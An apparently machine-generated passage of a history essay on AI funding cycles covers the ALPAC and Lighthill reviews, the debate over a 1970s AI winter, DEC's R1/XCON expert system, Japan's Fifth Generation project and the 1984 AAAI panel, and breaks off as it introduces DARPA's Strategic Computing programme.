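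Dostert told reporters that computers might be translating in important fields within "five, perhaps three, years". He got funding in 1956, after Soviet researchers had started a similar project. Officially it was a grant from the National Science Foundation, but most of the money came from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). The new Georgetown group studied the 1954 coding scheme for a few months and then abandoned it.

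### ALPAC: a review of translation

By 1963 the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation had been supporting machine translation for about a decade. That October the foundation's director, Leland Haworth, asked the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee to advise all three. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC, chaired by John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, first met in April 1964. Two of its members, Anthony Oettinger and David Hays, had done research on machine translation. According to Hutchins's *ALPAC* (1996), both had become disillusioned with it.

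In the National Academy of Sciences' *Language and Machines* (1966), Pierce and his colleagues judged machine translation research by the government's need for translation rather than as science because, they explained, the agencies had mostly paid for it with practical aims. They found hardly any unmet need. About 500 translators were looking for work through the US Employment Service, which had no requests for a full-time translator in Washington. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government translation bureau, had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in a typical month. A scientist could also learn to read Russian papers in his own field in 200 hours or less.

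The 1966 review then compared human translators with machine translation. The Air Force had been running a translation computer at its Foreign Technology Division in Ohio since February 1964, with human editors correcting its output.

| Method | Cost per 1,000 words | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force computer, with human editing | $36 | 109 days on average |
| Air Force's own translators | $40 | Not given |
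| Air Force's outside contractors | $33 | 65 days, plus 1.3 days for every 1,000 words |
| Joint Publications Research Service | $16 | 15 days for 50 pages |

Hutchins (2014) repeats the common summary that the committee found machine translation slower, less accurate and twice as expensive as human translation. The table supports "twice as expensive" only when the comparison is with the Joint Publications Research Service. The Air Force's computer was slightly cheaper than its human translators. Even the figure of $16 is not quite comparable, because the service counted English words and the Air Force counted Russian ones. Russian has no words for "a" and "the", so the English version of a text is usually longer. On the other hand, the service's price included overheads, while the figure for the computer left out overheads and the cost of the equipment.

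The computer translated about 7,600 words an hour, but documents took 109 days because they waited in queues for people to edit them, retype them and put the diagrams back in.

Hutchins points out that the committee judged quality mainly by an experiment by one of its members, the Harvard psychologist John Carroll, who evaluated both human and machine translations. From his results the committee assumed that people took twice as long to read the computer's unedited output as a good human translation. A 1965 study by the American Institutes for Research tested readers on different translations of the same Russian documents. In physics, people who read the unedited output were 10% less accurate and 21% slower than people who read a human translation, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Editing cut these gaps to 3%, 11% and 13%. In the earth sciences, editing hardly helped comprehension,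 which was 25% lower without it and 23% lower with it.

Another test was less conclusive. Seven editors ranked ten translations without knowing where they came from, and preferred those from the Joint Publications Research Service to those from the Air Force. With only five translations from each source, the difference could have been due to chance. Nearly all the editors gave last place to a rough draft by a human translator.

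The committee also printed four programs' translations of a Russian article on space biology. The Russian word *luk* means both "onion" and "bow", and the Air Force's program printed "onion/bow" in a list of plants. Another program translated the Russian term for guinea pigs as "maritime piglets". Bar-Hillel had predicted these kinds of mistake in 1960, since the dictionaries contained nothing that would let a computer work out that a bow is not a plant.

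Pierce and his colleagues then invited readers to compare these samples with the sentences from 1954, which were easier to read. Hutchins rightly considers this a serious flaw, because Garvin had written his rules to fit his sentences, whereas the later programs had to translate an article that nobody had prepared for them, and two of the four were still experimental. But the comparison shows how badly the 1954 demonstration had misled people about how well programs would translate ordinary text.

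### What ALPAC recommended, and what the agencies cut

The committee concluded that there had been "no machine translation of general scientific text" and that none was in immediate prospect. It defined machine translation as translation without human editing, so the Air Force's system did not count. It was more enthusiastic about computers as aids for human translators. In a small German experiment, translators using ordinary dictionaries took 66% longer on average than those who had a computer-made list of the technical terms in their text.

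The committee also wanted the government to keep supporting the scientific study of language with computers. Some of its sponsors at the academy worried that agencies would take the report as a reason to end that support as well, so Pierce wrote a separate statement recommending $2.5 million to $3 million a year for the subject, spread over four or five centres.

The committee paid too little attention to readers who preferred a bad translation now to a good one later. Nelson (1967), reporting on the affair for *Science*, spoke to François Kertesz of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, where 16 to 20 scientists regularly used unedited computer translations. Kertesz said the service was no cheaper than human translation but much quicker, and that the users were satisfied, although "no one is raving about the grammatical beauty". Troike (1976), in *The Future of MT*, adds that scientists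 at Oak Ridge and at Euratom, the European atomic energy organisation, chose machine translation when they could have had human translation instead.

The committee counted $19.8 million in government spending on machine translation and related work: $11.9 million from the armed forces, $6.6 million from the National Science Foundation and $1.3 million from the CIA. Hutchins thinks $12 million to $13 million is a more accurate figure for American research on translation. The larger total includes computer equipment, $1.4 million for a linguistics project at the University of Pennsylvania, and the committee's own cost of $59,000.

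It is harder to say how much the agencies cut afterwards. Wayne State University in Detroit continued its translation project until 1972 and the University of Texas continued until 1975, so a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes exaggerates when it says that the government cancelled all its funding for such projects. Other projects had ended before the committee reported. Georgetown, which the committee criticised by name, had received no funding since 1963.

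Nelson wrote that the sponsors had already been losing faith and reducing their spending for four or five years. The committee's figures only partly support this. Air Force spending fell from $1.5 million in 1959 to $561,000 in 1962. It rose to $2 million in 1964, when the new system in Ohio went into service, then fell to $680,000 in 1965. The National Science Foundation was still giving large grants in the spring of 1965, including $294,000 to a group at Chicago. The figures end in 1965, so they cannot show how much funding the field lost because of the report.

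Still, writers on the subject agree that the decline was steep. Troike called it the "virtual elimination" of government support, and Hutchins says that substantial American funding did not return for about twenty years. Troike nevertheless thought the cut timely, because the existing programs had exhausted most of the possibilities then available. The researchers at Georgetown disagreed. Their director, R. Ross Macdonald, told Nelson that "freely usable machine translation" would arrive in four to five years, perhaps sooner, which was almost the same thing Dostert had said thirteen years earlier.

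Machine translation had a winter of its own after 1966, but it did not spread to the main AI laboratories. The military funders on the committee's list were the Air Force, the Navy and the Army. ARPA, which paid for McCarthy's and Minsky's groups, is not on the list.

### Lighthill: why the research council wanted a review

British AI was much smaller than American AI and depended mainly on the Science Research Council, which paid for most scientific research in universities. In September 1971 its chairman, Brian Flowers, wrote to Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work on the flow of air and water. Lighthill had no background in AI. He explained in *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey*, finished in July 1972, that the council already had plenty of specialist information and wanted an independent view from outside the field. He described how AI looked "to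 a lay person after two months" of reading and discussion.

The largest AI group in Britain, at Edinburgh, was also involved in a local quarrel. Donald Michie, who had been a codebreaker with Alan Turing during the war, ran large projects there and attracted a lot of publicity. He had fallen out with some of his colleagues. Other departments, which had heavy teaching loads, resented a group of well-known people who did mostly research.

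Historians differ on how far this quarrel determined the outcome. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, a study based on the papers of both men, says more cautiously that the council gave Lighthill a "preliminary steer". The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) calls the steer quite strong and suggests that the council was worried about costs.

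Lighthill was certainly pleased with the effect on Michie. In 1982 he wrote to a later chairman of the council that the atmosphere his report created had allowed Edinburgh's main AI work to proceed very satisfactorily "while Michie moved to the sidelines". This is strong evidence of his opinion of Michie, but it does not prove that Flowers had asked for that result, because Lighthill was writing ten years later and defending his report.

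He might well have reached the same conclusions without any guidance. Agar shows that throughout his career Lighthill believed the best research was closely tied to practical problems. He had directed the Royal Aircraft Establishment and rewritten his most famous paper, on the noise that moving air makes, so that engine designers could understand it. He distrusted research with no particular use in mind, such as general research on intelligence.

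### Lighthill's evidence and conclusions

Lighthill worked from much less evidence than the American committee. He charged the council for thirty-nine days' work, at £12.60 a day. He listed about fifty people as sources, including McCarthy, Minsky and I. J. Good, but McCarthy complained that Lighthill did not refer to any specific papers. Lighthill ran no tests and collected no figures on costs. Michie was still protesting in the 1980s that Lighthill had been unqualified and hasty, and had not consulted enough experts, especially abroad.

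Lighthill divided the field into three categories:

- **A, advanced automation**, meant machines for practical jobs, such as reading print or guiding missiles.
- **B, building robots**, covered general research on machines that see, handle objects, use language or solve problems. Lighthill also called it the "bridge" between the other two.
- **C, computer-based study of the central nervous system**, meant using computer models to understand brains and behaviour.

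He approved of automation and brain research, although he found disappointments in both. He thought building robots was worthwhile only if it helped one of these fields, and that so far it had helped neither. He expected that within twenty-five years automation would become ordinary engineering, the study of the brain would merge with psychology and biology, and researchers would give up on building robots.

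His main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. He thought general methods worked on small problems but failed on real ones, unless the programmer supplied a lot of detailed knowledge about the subject. In proving mathematical theorems, he wrote, the explosion was "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power". This example came from automation, a category he approved of, so the explosion cannot have been his only reason for condemning the bridge.

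The best counterexample to Lighthill's criticism of the bridge category was SHRDLU, Winograd's program about toy blocks. Lighthill praised it highly but added that one success was not enough to vindicate the whole category. He was right to be careful, since nobody managed to extend SHRDLU much beyond its blocks.

### The replies and the televised debate

The council published the report in 1973 with comments from four other scientists. Roger Needham, a computer scientist at Cambridge, largely agreed with it. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, at Edinburgh, agreed that the main value of AI was what it could explain about human thought, but he wanted to study the mind's "software" and thought Lighthill cared too much about the brain's hardware. Michie and the psychologist Stuart Sutherland wrote the other two comments.

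Michie might have recognised Lighthill's three categories from a diagram he had drawn in a 1965 report for the council. It showed computing research as a dumbbell, with automation at one end and the study of the nervous system at the other. He called the bar between them a bridge and marked it with a question mark. Agar thinks the two pictures are so alike that Lighthill must have taken his from Michie, directly or indirectly.

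On 9 May 1973 Lighthill defended his conclusions at the Royal Institution in London, in a debate that the BBC filmed for its series *Controversy*. He argued that the general-purpose robot was a mirage. Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory, a former colleague of Michie's at Edinburgh, opposed him. Michie's group had a robot called Freddy that could find the parts of a wooden toy car in a heap and assemble them. This was impressive for 1973, but people first had to teach Freddy what the parts looked like and program the assembly, so it did little to show that a general-purpose robot was possible.

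McCarthy gave a fuller answer in a review of the published report. His main objection was that Lighthill's categories left out the science that AI researchers were trying to do, which was to study problem solving itself, regardless of who or what did it. For example, a chess player has to look ahead whether it is a person or a computer. Research on looking ahead in chess fit none of Lighthill's categories if the researcher wanted neither to sell a chess machine nor to explain the brain.

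Lighthill also pointed out that conventional engineers had built automatic landing systems for aeroplanes without help from AI. McCarthy replied that those systems relied on radio signals and a straight, clear runway. He said an aeroplane that had to find a dirt strip by sight, tell it apart from the roads, and avoid cows and potholes would need AI, but admitted that AI was not nearly ready for this.

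McCarthy wrote that "Lighthill had his shot at AI and missed," but he called the field "only moderately successful" so far, and guessed that it was advancing faster than most social sciences and more slowly than many physical ones. He answered the criticism about the combinatorial explosion by saying that researchers had always known about it, which did not help much because they had not solved it.

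Lighthill was largely right about the programs of 1973 but wrong about the future of the bridge category. Researchers kept working in it, and the language models of the 2020s fit it better than any other category because they are general programs that were not built to do one particular job or to explain the nervous system.

### Which British groups survived

According to the textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, the British government ended support for AI research in all but two universities on the basis of the report. Other accounts name three exceptions: Edinburgh, Sussex and Essex. The textbook passage gives no amount in pounds, and counting universities can be misleading because a group that lost its council grants might have continued with teaching money or under another name.

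AI research continued at Edinburgh, but the university reorganised it in 1974 and gave Michie a small research unit of his own, apart from the main department. In 1977 researchers there produced a fast version of Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Needham, who had agreed with Lighthill in 1973, and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer carried out another review of British AI in 1982. They recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. Michie took early retirement from the university that year.

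Lighthill's effect abroad is much less certain. Eleven American researchers, including Nils Nilsson of SRI, wrote to Flowers a week after the debate, and Charles Rosen of SRI sent another letter in June. They clearly thought the report mattered. But ARPA had begun demanding short-term results in about 1970, before Flowers approached Lighthill, so the report cannot have started the change. At most it gave American officials another argument for what they were already doing.

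### The dispute over a first winter

People who believe in a first winter usually date it from 1974 to 1980. They cite the British cuts, DARPA's decision not to renew its speech programme, and SRI's trouble getting money for robots. These all happened, but grants to particular laboratories show only how those laboratories fared. The National Research Council found that DARPA's funding for Stanford, MIT and Carnegie Mellon did not fall much, and most other American universities had never had a big AI contract from ARPA to lose.

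Recollections of the period are gloomy, but some concern the difficulty of the research rather than funding. Danny Hillis, who later founded a supercomputer company, visited MIT's AI laboratory as a first-year student in 1974 and found the subject in "explosive growth". When he joined the laboratory as a graduate student a few years later, the problems looked harder, and methods that worked in simple demonstrations were failing on larger tasks. Muehlhauser, who repeats the story, concludes from several histories that by the middle of the decade most researchers had realised how difficult human-level AI would be. That is good evidence that expectations fell, but researchers can become more realistic without losing their grants, and a student's impression of one laboratory is weak evidence about the others.

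Haigh's evidence against a winter is mostly about people. Membership of SIGART, the AI interest group, nearly tripled between 1973 and the middle of 1978. Its growth sped up in what were supposedly the coldest years, from about 19% a year between 1969 and 1973 to about 23% a year. General enthusiasm for computing does not explain this, because SIGART's parent body, the Association for Computing Machinery, grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. By the end of that period, one in eleven of the association's members belonged to SIGART.

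These figures rule out a general loss of interest in AI among American computer scientists, but they cannot show whether the members had jobs or grants in the subject. Many members worked in other fields, and if their number grew quickly enough, membership could rise while the big laboratories shrank. The figures also show very little about Britain.

The international AI conference of 1977, which had nearly 1,000 registered participants, is a better sign of active research. But one conference cannot show a trend, and some participants may have come only to listen. Haigh's other measure, how often the phrase "artificial intelligence" appeared in print, is weaker still because it includes attacks on the subject, and several of the best-known books about AI in the 1970s argued that it would fail.

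Nilsson's opinion carries some weight because he worked at SRI, which suffered more than most. He accepts that the Mansfield Amendment and the Lighthill report made basic research difficult, but he calls 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes" and says the promise of useful applications kept up total funding from government and industry. His period includes the early 1980s, when funding was plentiful, so it could hide a few years of low funding at the start. Later events may also have influenced his view of the late 1970s.

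Haigh has the better case for American AI as a whole. A winter requires a sharp fall in both funding and belief, and the evidence from the United States in the 1970s shows lower expectations and trouble for certain projects, but also a growing number of interested people. Haigh calls his figures in Communications of the ACM only a first step, and a yearly total of all AI grants would be a much better test. The word "winter" fits Britain better, because many British groups lost their main sponsor after 1973 and the council did not hear a recommendation to rebuild Edinburgh until 1982.

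## How the expert-system boom was built, and who warned of its end in 1984

American companies began spending heavily on AI in the early 1980s, while many British groups were still waiting for their funding to recover. The companies were buying expert systems, and much of the evidence that these programs could save money came from one that the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a large computer maker in Massachusetts, used to check its customers' orders.

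By then most AI researchers had lost faith in general methods of reasoning and were trying to give programs more knowledge instead. Edward Feigenbaum's group at Stanford, which had written DENDRAL for chemists, then built MYCIN, which diagnosed blood infections. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed specialists, wrote down what they knew as rules, and ran the program on test cases. When the program made a mistake, the engineer traced the rules that had caused it and asked the specialists what to change. According to Haigh in Communications of the ACM, Feigenbaum claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules were enough to match a skilled professional.

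### The ordering problem at DEC

DEC let customers choose their own components, so most of the computers it sold were one of a kind. Customers ordering a VAX-11/780, a machine that filled several cabinets, could choose from about 420 components. Some orders left out essential parts or combined parts that did not work together. Employees called technical editors had to find these mistakes and draw up instructions for assembling each machine. DEC had tried and failed several times to write an ordinary program for the job.

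In 1978 Sam Fuller, a computer scientist who had moved from Carnegie Mellon to DEC, suggested that his old department might do better. John McDermott, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon, recalls in *The Formative Years* that the manager in charge wanted to believe this but would not pay for it. McDermott therefore wrote a prototype first, which took about three months of work. He named it R1, after a joke about someone who four years earlier couldn't even say "knowledge engineer" and now "are one". DEC called it XCON, for "expert configurator".

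### How R1 worked

R1 used three stores of information. A database held about eight properties of each component, such as its size and voltage. A working memory held the facts about the current order, including the components the customer had asked for and the parts of the machine the program had already assembled. A third store held the rules, which McDermott wrote after talking to DEC's specialists.

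The program compared its rules with the facts in working memory and found every rule whose conditions were all true. If several rules qualified, it chose a more specific rule over a more general one. It then carried out, or "fired", the chosen rule, which added, changed or removed facts. These changes could make other rules apply, so the program repeated the cycle. McDermott divided the job into subtasks, such as filling the main cabinet or choosing cables, and each rule could fire only during its own subtask.

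McDermott (1980), in *R1*, printed the results for one order. The customer had asked for 36 items, but some were packages of many parts, and R1 had to deal with 142 components. They included two unibus adaptors, which connect the computer to devices such as printers. Each adaptor needs a power supply with a voltage regulator called an H7101, and the order contained only one of these regulators. R1 had a rule for this situation, which in slightly simplified English is:

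- **If** the current subtask is assigning power supplies,
- and a unibus adaptor is in a cabinet, in a known position,
- and the cabinet has room for that adaptor's power supply,
- and a power supply is available,
- and no H7101 regulator is available,
- **then** add an H7101 regulator to the order.

R1's output lists an H7101 among the five parts it added. McDermott's record of the run lists only subtasks, so it does not prove that this rule fired. It does show that R1 began assigning power supplies at step 248, just after it placed the adaptors.

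Once working memory contained a spare regulator, two other rules applied. A general rule put a power supply in the cabinet for any module of this kind, and a more specific one put in the power supply and the regulator together. R1 used the specific rule. McDermott could therefore handle an exception by adding a rule, without changing the general one.

R1 also found a problem that the customer had probably missed. The order included ten disk drives of one type but only one controller, which could run eight. R1 left two drives unconnected and added a note that the customer might have forgotten a second controller.

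R1 did little searching. McDermott estimated that there were about three possible paths at each of roughly 1,000 steps. A program that tried every sequence would face 3¹⁰⁰⁰ possibilities, a number with 478 digits, but R1 usually followed only one because it could order its decisions so that later choices did not spoil earlier ones. The main exception was fitting circuit boards into a limited number of boxes, where R1 sometimes had to try several arrangements, though it needed only one in 18 of 20 sample orders. An average order took about 1,050 steps and two and a half minutes.

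R1 was unusual in this respect. MYCIN, for example, worked backwards from each possible infection to the patient's test results. R1 avoided the combinatorial explosion because its task had a convenient structure that many tasks lack.

### How large and how accurate it was

McDermott showed his prototype of R1 to about 60 people at DEC in April 1979. It handled simple orders correctly, and he guessed that it had about half the rules it needed, but it had about a third. DEC's specialists could easily describe the main steps of their work, but they were bad at listing the exceptions. They assured McDermott that they had told him everything, then asked how R1 could have produced the output it did.

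| Date | Rules | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | About 250 | Prototype for simple orders |
| September 1979 | About 750 | McDermott had added rules for exceptions |
| June 1980 | About 500 | His group had rewritten the program in a better rule language |
| December 1980 | About 850 | It could also plan the layout of a room and follow customers' special requirements |
| By 1984 | 2,500 | It covered every VAX-11 model made in the United States and some other machines |

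The last figure comes from *R1 And Beyond* by Stephen Polit, who worked on AI at DEC. Haigh's figure of 480 rules for the first release counts only those about configuration. McDermott's 1980 report gives a total of 772, including rules for jobs such as counting parts and printing results. Even 480 rules for one model of computer is a lot compared with Feigenbaum's few hundred for a whole profession.

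Late in 1979, six specialists checked R1's results for 50 orders and found 12 mistakes, ten of them in details that human editors did not work out. McDermott corrected the rules. By April 1980, R1 had processed more than 300 further orders, and specialists had rejected nine of the results, which makes it about 97% accurate.

R1 did much worse during the rest of 1980. From May to December, staff at DEC's plants filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. About a fifth of the problems were staff misunderstandings, and another fifth were errors in the data staff had entered. If each report concerned one problem, faults in R1's rules or component descriptions affected about a quarter of all orders. DEC had expected R1 to get at least 90% right by then. McDermott explained that the specialists had tested R1 on only a tiny fraction of the possible orders, so its rules were still very incomplete.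 R1 did improve, and by 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98% accuracy, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*.

Accuracy was one difficulty, and incomplete orders were another. DEC had wanted a program that would complete them, and R1 did, but in July 1980 a manager complained that this made it less useful. About a fifth of orders lacked something. The plant assembled what it could and asked the customer about the rest, so workers could not use a diagram that included parts nobody had ordered. McDermott and two DEC engineers changed R1 to process such orders a second time without the additions.

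### Forty million dollars

XCON is best known for saving DEC $40 million, but accounts differ on what the sum covers. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that DEC boasted of saving more than $40 million a year with XCON and a related system. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* gives $25 million a year for XCON alone, as does Middlesex University. Another common account gives $40 million as the total for XCON's first six years.

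The two yearly figures are compatible because the higher one covers two systems. The six-year total of $40 million is much lower, and the number of orders does not show which version is right. Over 80,000 orders, that total is $500 an order, while $25 million a year for six years is nearly $1,900. Either amount is believable for computers that often cost more than $100,000.

None of these accounts explains how DEC worked out the savings, or whether it subtracted the cost of running the program. That cost was considerable. By the end of 1980 DEC had twelve people looking after R1, and Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest expense of an expert system. DEC also had a commercial reason to publicise the success, since it had been the main supplier of computers to AI laboratories in the 1970s. XCON probably did save DEC a lot of money, but the figure of $40 million a year is DEC's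 own estimate.

### From one success to an industry

According to Time, XCON was for several years the only expert system in commercial use by which companies could judge the technology. They would therefore hear about DEC's experience, which was encouraging. Polit found it somewhat ironic that DEC had suddenly gained the image of a leader in AI from a project to which it had at first committed little.

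Many founders of AI companies came from laboratories that ARPA had funded. Feigenbaum co-founded three companies, and John McDermott founded the Carnegie Group. Peter Hart had worked at SRI until the money for its robot project ran out. He then became known for PROSPECTOR, an expert system that helped geologists look for mineral deposits, and ran an AI laboratory for the oil-services company Schlumberger. In 1983 he started a company called Syntelligence with Richard Duda, another SRI veteran. Hart remembered that a new company seemed to form every week.

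These companies often sold a "shell", an expert system without the rules. Feigenbaum's group had made the first well-known one, EMYCIN, by taking the medical knowledge out of MYCIN and keeping the part that applied the rules. A bank or an oil company could in principle buy a shell and fill it with its own specialists' knowledge. Shells were convenient to sell because every customer could get the same one, but the buyer still had to do most of the work. McDermott's group and DEC had taken about a year to collect the first 750 rules for XCON, even with DEC's specialists helping.

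Other companies sold the computers. Researchers from MIT started two rival firms, Symbolics and Lisp Machine Incorporated, to make Lisp machines. Texas Instruments and Xerox entered the market too. The machines came with excellent tools for writing and correcting large programs.

Large companies also set up their own AI groups. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, lists IBM, DEC, Texas Instruments, General Electric and General Motors among those that built expert systems for internal use. IBM had shut down its AI research in 1959, according to McCarthy, and did not put an executive in charge of AI until 1984.

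There were not enough trained people for all these groups. DEC engineers with no background in AI had needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could maintain XCON themselves. DEC then created a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship, meant only to train people to support expert systems, not to do research. Many companies were less patient, and Haigh writes that anyone who could claim a few months' experience of AI could get a well-paid job.

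Senator reports that estimates of commercial investment in expert systems are typically around $1 billion for 1985 alone. He does not divide this between start-ups and companies' internal projects, so the figure is only a rough guide, but it is several times what the American government was spending on AI research. *Expert Systems*, the text of a 1985–86 Computer Museum exhibit, says that industry was using several hundred such programs. The industry was therefore still growing a year after the supposed collapse of 1984.

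### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Governments also joined the boom, largely because of Japan. In 1981 Japan announced a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers, after the four generations that had used vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and microprocessors. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry paid for a new research institute in Tokyo, ICOT, which opened in 1982. Its researchers planned to build machines with many processors working in parallel to draw logical conclusions from large stores of knowledge. They based their programming on Prolog, a logic language that Edinburgh researchers had helped to develop, and hoped people could communicate with the machines in ordinary language.

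The Japanese project was much more ambitious than anything DEC was doing. XCON ran on an ordinary computer and solved one problem, while the Japanese planned new hardware, new software and a new way of using computers, all within ten years.

Feigenbaum presented the project as an economic threat to the United States. He warned that only massive public investment in expert systems could stop Japan from overtaking America in computing, as it had in televisions and motorcycles. He called for "a kind of space shuttle program". Haigh describes the campaign as hugely successful. Feigenbaum knew the subject as well as anyone, but he also had a financial interest because he had helped found companies that sold expert systems.

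The comparison with motorcycles was weak because Japanese companies had overtaken their American competitors by selling good motorcycles, but had no such lead in expert systems. Surveys in the later 1980s suggested that they were no further ahead than European companies in using expert systems, and that more than half the products they used came from the United States.

The fear still had large effects. DARPA started its Strategic Computing programme in 1983, Britain launched the Alvey programme, and the European Community set up a joint research programme called ESPRIT. American companies formed a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation.

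### Narrow products and wide expectations

Few of the boom's products were attempts at human-level AI. Expert systems had no common sense, could not learn, and were unreliable outside their own subjects. Visitors to the Computer Museum could bargain with one program for a box of strawberries and ask another to recommend a wine, but neither program could do the other's task.

Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, wrote that "high-road" systems, which reason from a detailed set of facts about a subject, were usually too slow for large real problems and were used only for research. "Middle-road" systems relied on specialists' knowledge and ready-made tactics instead of first principles. XCON fits the second description, since it contained a rule about when a regulator was needed but nothing about how electricity works.

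Even narrow products needed a suitable task. McDermott and his colleagues had almost begun with DEC's older PDP-11 computers, which had more than ten times as many components as the VAX and looser rules for combining them. He thought that DEC would probably never have adopted R1 if they had. A company that read about XCON could not easily tell whether its own problem was more like configuring a VAX or a PDP-11.

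The most ambitious exception was Cyc, which Doug Lenat, a former Stanford and Carnegie Mellon researcher, led at the new American consortium. Lenat wanted to write down enough everyday knowledge for a program to learn the rest by reading books and newspapers. He estimated that writing it down would take about 2,000 person-years. The project was close to the universal encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel had dismissed in 1960.

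Some customers did not realise how narrow the products were. Roger Schank, an AI researcher at Yale, met a property developer who wanted to build an industrial park only for expert-system companies. The developer thought an expert system contained everything that somebody knew and behaved like that person. When Schank told him that nobody knew how to do that yet, the developer replied that this was what expert systems were.

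McDermott had told everyone that R1 would need a long apprenticeship and would still make occasional mistakes afterwards, as human experts do. He suspected that his supporters at DEC had accepted the apprenticeship but still expected the mistakes to stop one day. A finished program has no bugs by definition, he wrote, but "when experts are finished, on the other hand, they're dead."

### The 1984 panel

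Schank told the story of the property developer at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence in Austin, Texas, in the summer of 1984. The meeting had begun to resemble a trade show. Drew McDermott of Yale had organised a panel on whether the boom would end badly, and the speakers included John McDermott, who wrote R1.

Drew McDermott described a deep unease among researchers who had been in the field for more than about four years, according to the transcript he and his colleagues published the following year. He then outlined the worst that could happen by 1989. DARPA's autonomous vehicles would "fail to roll", the Fifth Generation project would lead nowhere, and the Japanese government would pull out of computing. Every start-up would fail, and large companies would lose interest. Nobody would get money for anything connected with AI, so researchers would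 rename their projects.

He said this was what some people called the "AI Winter", but the transcript does not show who coined the phrase. He thought both the worst case and a milder version were unlikely, but he wanted researchers to discipline themselves and educate the public to prevent a winter.

Schank was much gloomier. He was afraid of what big business would think, though he did not care about the opinion of the press or the public. Companies such as Schlumberger, Hewlett-Packard and Exxon were starting AI groups, but there were not enough AI researchers to staff them, and many members had only read a book on the subject. Schank expected these groups to produce less than their companies hoped. The companies' presidents would then complain about the wasted millions to people "at the Secretary of Defense level", and research funding would suffer. He had no evidence for this last step,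 but it was plausible because the field depended so heavily on the Defense Department.

Schank also worried that researchers had stopped doing science. An ARPA official had told him that the agency had more research money than researchers to spend it on, while start-ups and large companies were hiring the people who might have done the work. To Schank, the "dark ages" in the panel's title meant a time when students believed that a doctorate consisted of building another expert system.

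Schank also admitted to a ten-year forecast of his own. In about 1974 his colleague Eugene Charniak had warned him that he was promising too much, and Schank had answered that he could do all the things he had promised in ten years. With the ten years now up, he said, "I haven't done them," and he was no longer sure that fifty would be enough.

Ron Ohlander, who managed AI research at DARPA, was more optimistic. He expected many failures and a shake-out among both the machine makers and the expert-system companies "in the not too distant future", but he thought there would be enough successes to keep people interested. He also thought government funding would continue and probably increase. The Army, Navy and Air Force were all starting AI programmes. In his earlier job at the Navy's electronics command, nearly every computing project he looked at had run into trouble, but the Navy kept buying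 computer systems because some of them worked.

Someone in the audience asked Ohlander whether DARPA might abandon its new speech research as it had abandoned the speech programme of the 1970s. He had not been there at the time, but colleagues had told him that managers ended the programme to make room for other things and that most of DARPA's AI research stayed intact. This second-hand account agrees with the evidence that funding for the main laboratories held up. Ohlander put the chances of DARPA abandoning speech research again at "nil", but his confidence depended partly on the enthusiasm of its director at the time, Robert Cooper, who could be replaced.

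B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University said there might be an "AI dusk" rather than a winter or a continued boom, and that it could even be better than the hard sunshine in Austin. He thought the useful products of the time were about 10% AI and 90% other things, and that commercial work might eventually separate from the research, leaving researchers free to study harder problems. He worried that many people believed more of the same, such as 30,000 rules or a faster machine, would be enough. He also expected people to blame AI when systems failed because their builders could not analyse a subject well enough to write good rules for it.

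John McDermott questioned whether disappointment would lead to cuts. Customers might overestimate what expert systems could do, how easy they were to build, how often projects succeeded, or how reliable the finished programs were, but he argued that they would simply learn more about the technology. A manager who had hoped for a perfect system and got a useful one would still be better off. McDermott also found that the people he met in companies were usually more cautious than he was.

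That was true at DEC, where he had spent years trying to overcome what he called "a sea of caution", and where the project's managers had worked hard to keep expectations low. But DEC was probably a poor guide to companies that joined the boom later, after reading about XCON's success. One member of the audience said that companies which sent their staff to a tutorial and gave them a book did have high expectations. Another asked which expert systems had succeeded in the last five years, apart from R1, which was "fast becoming ancient history". John McDermott named several, but he did not know how much people used the ones outside DEC or how much money they saved.

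In the discussion, a man from one of the fifty largest American companies said his group of four was trying to drop the term "AI", and was replacing "expert systems" with "knowledge systems", to stop colleagues from expecting too much. This group was already changing the names at the height of the boom, whereas researchers in Drew McDermott's worst-case scenario did so after the money had gone.

### Who gave the warning

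Roger Schank's warning of an AI winter appears in the transcript of the panel discussion that made the phrase famous. Later accounts often credit Marvin Minsky as well, but he was not on the panel. His name comes up once, when the science journalist Mitchell Waldrop mentions that he and Minsky had attended a seminar run by the writer Isaac Asimov earlier that week. Minsky may have given a similar warning elsewhere.

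Schank warned that disappointed companies could cause researchers to lose their funding, which is close to what later accounts describe. But he spoke of "doomsday" and "dark ages". Drew McDermott introduced the term "AI Winter", which he presented as other people's name for a disaster he did not expect.

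## Strategic Computing: the Pentagon's ten-year plan for machine intelligence, 1983 to 1993

DARPA launched Strategic Computing in October 1983, and the vehicles that Drew McDermott imagined failing "to roll" were part of it. Over ten years the programme spent about $1 billion on top of the agency's existing computing budget. Fear of Japan's Fifth Generation project helped persuade Congress to fund it. In the 1960s the agency, then called ARPA, had given money to a few laboratories and let them decide how to use it, but for Strategic Computing it named three military machines it wanted and published a schedule for building them.

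The main history of the programme is *Strategic Computing* by Roland and Shiman (2002). DARPA commissioned the book and later withdrew its support. The two historians never got full access to the agency's files, though former employees gave them many papers kept in garages and attics.

### Where the dates came from

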